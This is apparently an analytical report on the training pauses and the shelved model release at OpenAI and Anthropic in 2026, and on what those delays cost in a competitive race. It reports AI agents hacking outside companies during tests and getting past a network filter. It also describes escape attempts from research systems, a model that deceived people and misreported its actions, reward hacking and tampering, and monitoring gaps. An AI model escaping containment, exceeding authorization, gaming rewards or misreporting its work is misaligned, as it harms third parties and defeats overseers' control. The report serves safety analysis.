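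The argument for pausing so late is that AI speeds up safety research more as it improves. A six-month pause yields eighteen months of work at human speed if AI triples the speed of research, and five years if AI makes it ten times as fast. The draft doesn't recommend waiting for still more capable AI, because people would then have to hold it back until they understood what it had done.

Continuing until that point is dangerous because the company may lose control before it pauses. Under the draft's plan, the company accepts some of this risk to have more time later. The draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* similarly allows an imaginary developer to take dangerous steps if they reduce the overall risk.

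A leader can occasionally slow down without losing any of its lead. According to the draft, if Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, they slow down whenever American companies do. The lead stays the same, and everyone gains time. How realistic this is depends on how well a rival can advance on its own. A company that slows down because it believes its rivals can't advance without it may discover its mistake too late.

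A large alignment tax would remain a problem after the pause. If the tax is small, the leader can give the safe method to its competitors, who have little reason to refuse it. If the tax is large, competitors in a hurry will not use the method, and they could still overtake the leader while it continues to use it. The leader would then have to stay ahead indefinitely, get governments to make everyone use the method, or stop its rivals by sabotage.

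The draft also discusses a company that stops improving its AI, lets a competitor overtake it and puts all its resources into safety research that the new leader could use. This strategy would not require a lead, but the new leader would have to be willing to apply the results. According to the draft, a company's chief executive is very unlikely to agree to it.

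## The training pauses and the shelved release of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work for weeks at a time, though neither let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety. One of OpenAI's delays may have been the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

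### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own AI agents. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could safely restart. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded when it succeeds at tasks. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the barriers around its research systems and monitor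 more of its training. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. It had a second concern by August 7, when it decided that Astra, a new model that had taken no part in the attack, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It didn't publish the hold's start date. If the hold began on July 21, when OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

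Anthropic had similar trouble. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, after an outside partner mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also halted reinforcement learning in its higher-risk *environments*, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed. An outside commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's, but Anthropic did not disclose what share of its training had stopped.

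OpenAI paused training again in September. On September 20, an agent learning to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at September 20, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so the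 wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days. The models now train without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During this pause, on September 28, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model deceived people more often than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond what users had authorized without asking, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

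Anthropic announced the longest delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and other safety work.

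### What the time was worth

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a delay stopped all progress, it would therefore cost:

points lost = 15 × days ÷ 365

| Delay | Length | Cost if all progress stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.6 points |
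| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, if it began on July 21 | 38 days | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | at least 42 days | at least 1.7 points |

The costs in the first two rows can't be added together, because the hold on the largest run probably overlapped with the two-week pause.

These figures are probably too high for a partial pause. OpenAI's researchers could still design new methods, run smaller experiments and prepare the next training run while reinforcement learning was on hold. If half of the company's progress came from work that continued, the two-week pause set it back 0.3 points instead of 0.6. Anthropic can likewise improve its plans for the next model before pretraining starts in January.

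But the formula does not give a strict maximum, because a pause can have effects that outlast it. OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a number. Its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If that work accounts for a quarter of the company's computing, the total rises by 5%. If computing grows fivefold per year, that increase corresponds to a delay of eleven days, as long as the September pause.

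Counting only the days of delay leaves out the staff time that was diverted. In the spring, well before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The move may have slowed product development more than research, although some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning to help.

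The loss from a cancelled release is harder to estimate. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the shelved model's base and train it further. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the result, making the model acceptable took roughly that long. But if OpenAI already planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it lost a product but no development time. Dropping the earlier release may even have freed staff to finish the later one sooner.

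OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Release*, a list of its products, describes Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release need not delay development.

### Whether rivals gained ground

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It then released its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). For about a week, both rivals had a newer leading model than OpenAI.

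On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work that takes many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's results in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was therefore 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The pauses did not put OpenAI behind Anthropic on this test, but OpenAI published the comparison itself, and it covers only one kind of work, so it doesn't show which company led overall.

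The rivals also don't show what would have happened without pauses. Anthropic had stopped some of its training in the summer. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, and Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. None of the four companies was free of such incidents.

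It is also too early to see the full effect. Companies had probably done much of the work on their November models before September. Anthropic's postponed pretraining can affect only models released after January.

### Safety as the cause of delay, and as its cure

One interpretation is that the companies accepted the speed penalty that Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model. Two capable developers paused training when they could have continued. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for this interpretation, because it had overcome its predecessor's "laziness" and might have sold well. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

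Anthropic's postponed pretraining fits this interpretation even better. Amodei wrote that no particular incident or concern had prompted it, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. A corner-cutting project would presumably have started in November. But Anthropic is using some of the time to protect its models from theft. A corner-cutting project trying to keep its lead would also have reason to do this, so safety doesn't account for all six weeks of the delay.

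The other interpretation is that unsafe AI caused most of the delays. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test in July, there would have been no attack to investigate and less reason to stop training. The company later built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. A company whose agents all behaved like Astra might have kept training through the summer.

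However, the persistence that causes trouble may also be useful, since any developer would like a model that doesn't give up on a difficult programming task. OpenAI describes a model that can pursue an objective through repeated attempts over a long time. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated system, but this one often kept looking for a way out. Astra's results suggest that a model can be persistent and still respect limits, but GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse in this respect, so the improvement was not secure.

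Safer models would have saved OpenAI time because OpenAI reacts when its models misbehave. A project that cuts corners might not react, so the time it would save with safer models depends on which problems it could ignore without hurting its own progress.

### What a careless developer would have saved

Some of the faults would have been a problem for any developer. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its scoring system. It wrote notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company stopped all changes to its main reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

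Anthropic spent some of this time on ordinary quality control, since a developer that cares only about ability would also have good reason to repair many of the same environments. But a careless developer could have skipped the checks aimed at other dangers. For example, Anthropic looked for training that accidentally rewarded or punished a model's written reasoning, the danger that Baker and colleagues had demonstrated.

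Anthropic has some evidence of what happens if developers leave such faults alone. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its isolated system, attacked other companies' computers and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in simulations of cybersecurity tests. The experiment supports the view that careless training makes incidents like the July attack more likely. But because Anthropic chose only faulty environments, the experiment doesn't show how often such incidents would happen in an ordinary careless project.

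The September incident would have been easier to ignore because, according to IANS, OpenAI's scoring system had already correctly penalized what the agent did. A careless developer could have closed the gap in the network filter and continued. If the fix took one day, the developer would have saved up to ten of the eleven days. It could also have kept training the model involved, which OpenAI abandoned.

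If a careless developer had also dealt with the July attack in three days instead of pausing for two weeks, the two shortcuts together would have saved 21 days, or about 6% of a year. Yudkowsky's minimum for a one-year project is an extra six months, more than eight times as long. The 21 days exclude the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run, the cancelled release and the time spent on everyday safety work, so the total could be considerably higher.

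The pauses also did not produce an AI that anyone had shown to be safe. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found while reviewing OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal that its models were misaligned this severely. The weeks lost in 2026 therefore measure only how long particular repairs took.

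A developer that ignores incidents also puts itself at risk. An agent that can escape from an isolated system may damage the developer's own computers or expose its secrets, and Anthropic now treats its own models as a possible threat to its security. But when an agent attacks another company, most of the harm falls on the victim. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. A careless developer would be hurt by such activity only if customers left, victims sued or a government intervened.

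The attorney general of Florida, for example, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Suppose that ignoring an incident saves a developer fourteen days but might lead to a six-month ban. The gamble shortens its expected schedule only if the chance of a ban is below:

14 days ÷ 180 days = 7.8%

A company in a country with strict courts may face a higher chance than that, and a secret government project may face almost none. Whether a careless project faces consequences for its AI's behaviour therefore depends partly on who can impose them.

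### What developers say about the price

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy applies the comparison of lead and development gap. Anthropic evidently expected a pause to delay it enough to matter in a race.

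Nine months later the company postponed pretraining anyway. It may have thought its lead was long enough to cover the six-week delay, so the postponement does not show that its February reasoning was wrong. A six-week delay with no emergency is also much easier to accept than an open-ended halt. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

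Investors did not seem to expect the delay to be costly. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the time the company announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Meanwhile, he wants the industry to slow down.

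The slowdown he proposes is much longer than any of the pauses of 2026. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for "an extra year or two", roughly nine to seventeen times the six weeks Anthropic has given up. Careful developers who took two years would probably lose any lead they had unless their rivals slowed down too.

Anthropic can put safety before speed in its own work, but it cannot slow the whole industry alone, so it wants governments and companies to agree to slow down together in a way that outsiders can verify. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved. A developer that cut corners would then have to wait for the same safety work as everyone else, provided that the law applied where the developer operated and inspectors could tell what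 it was training.
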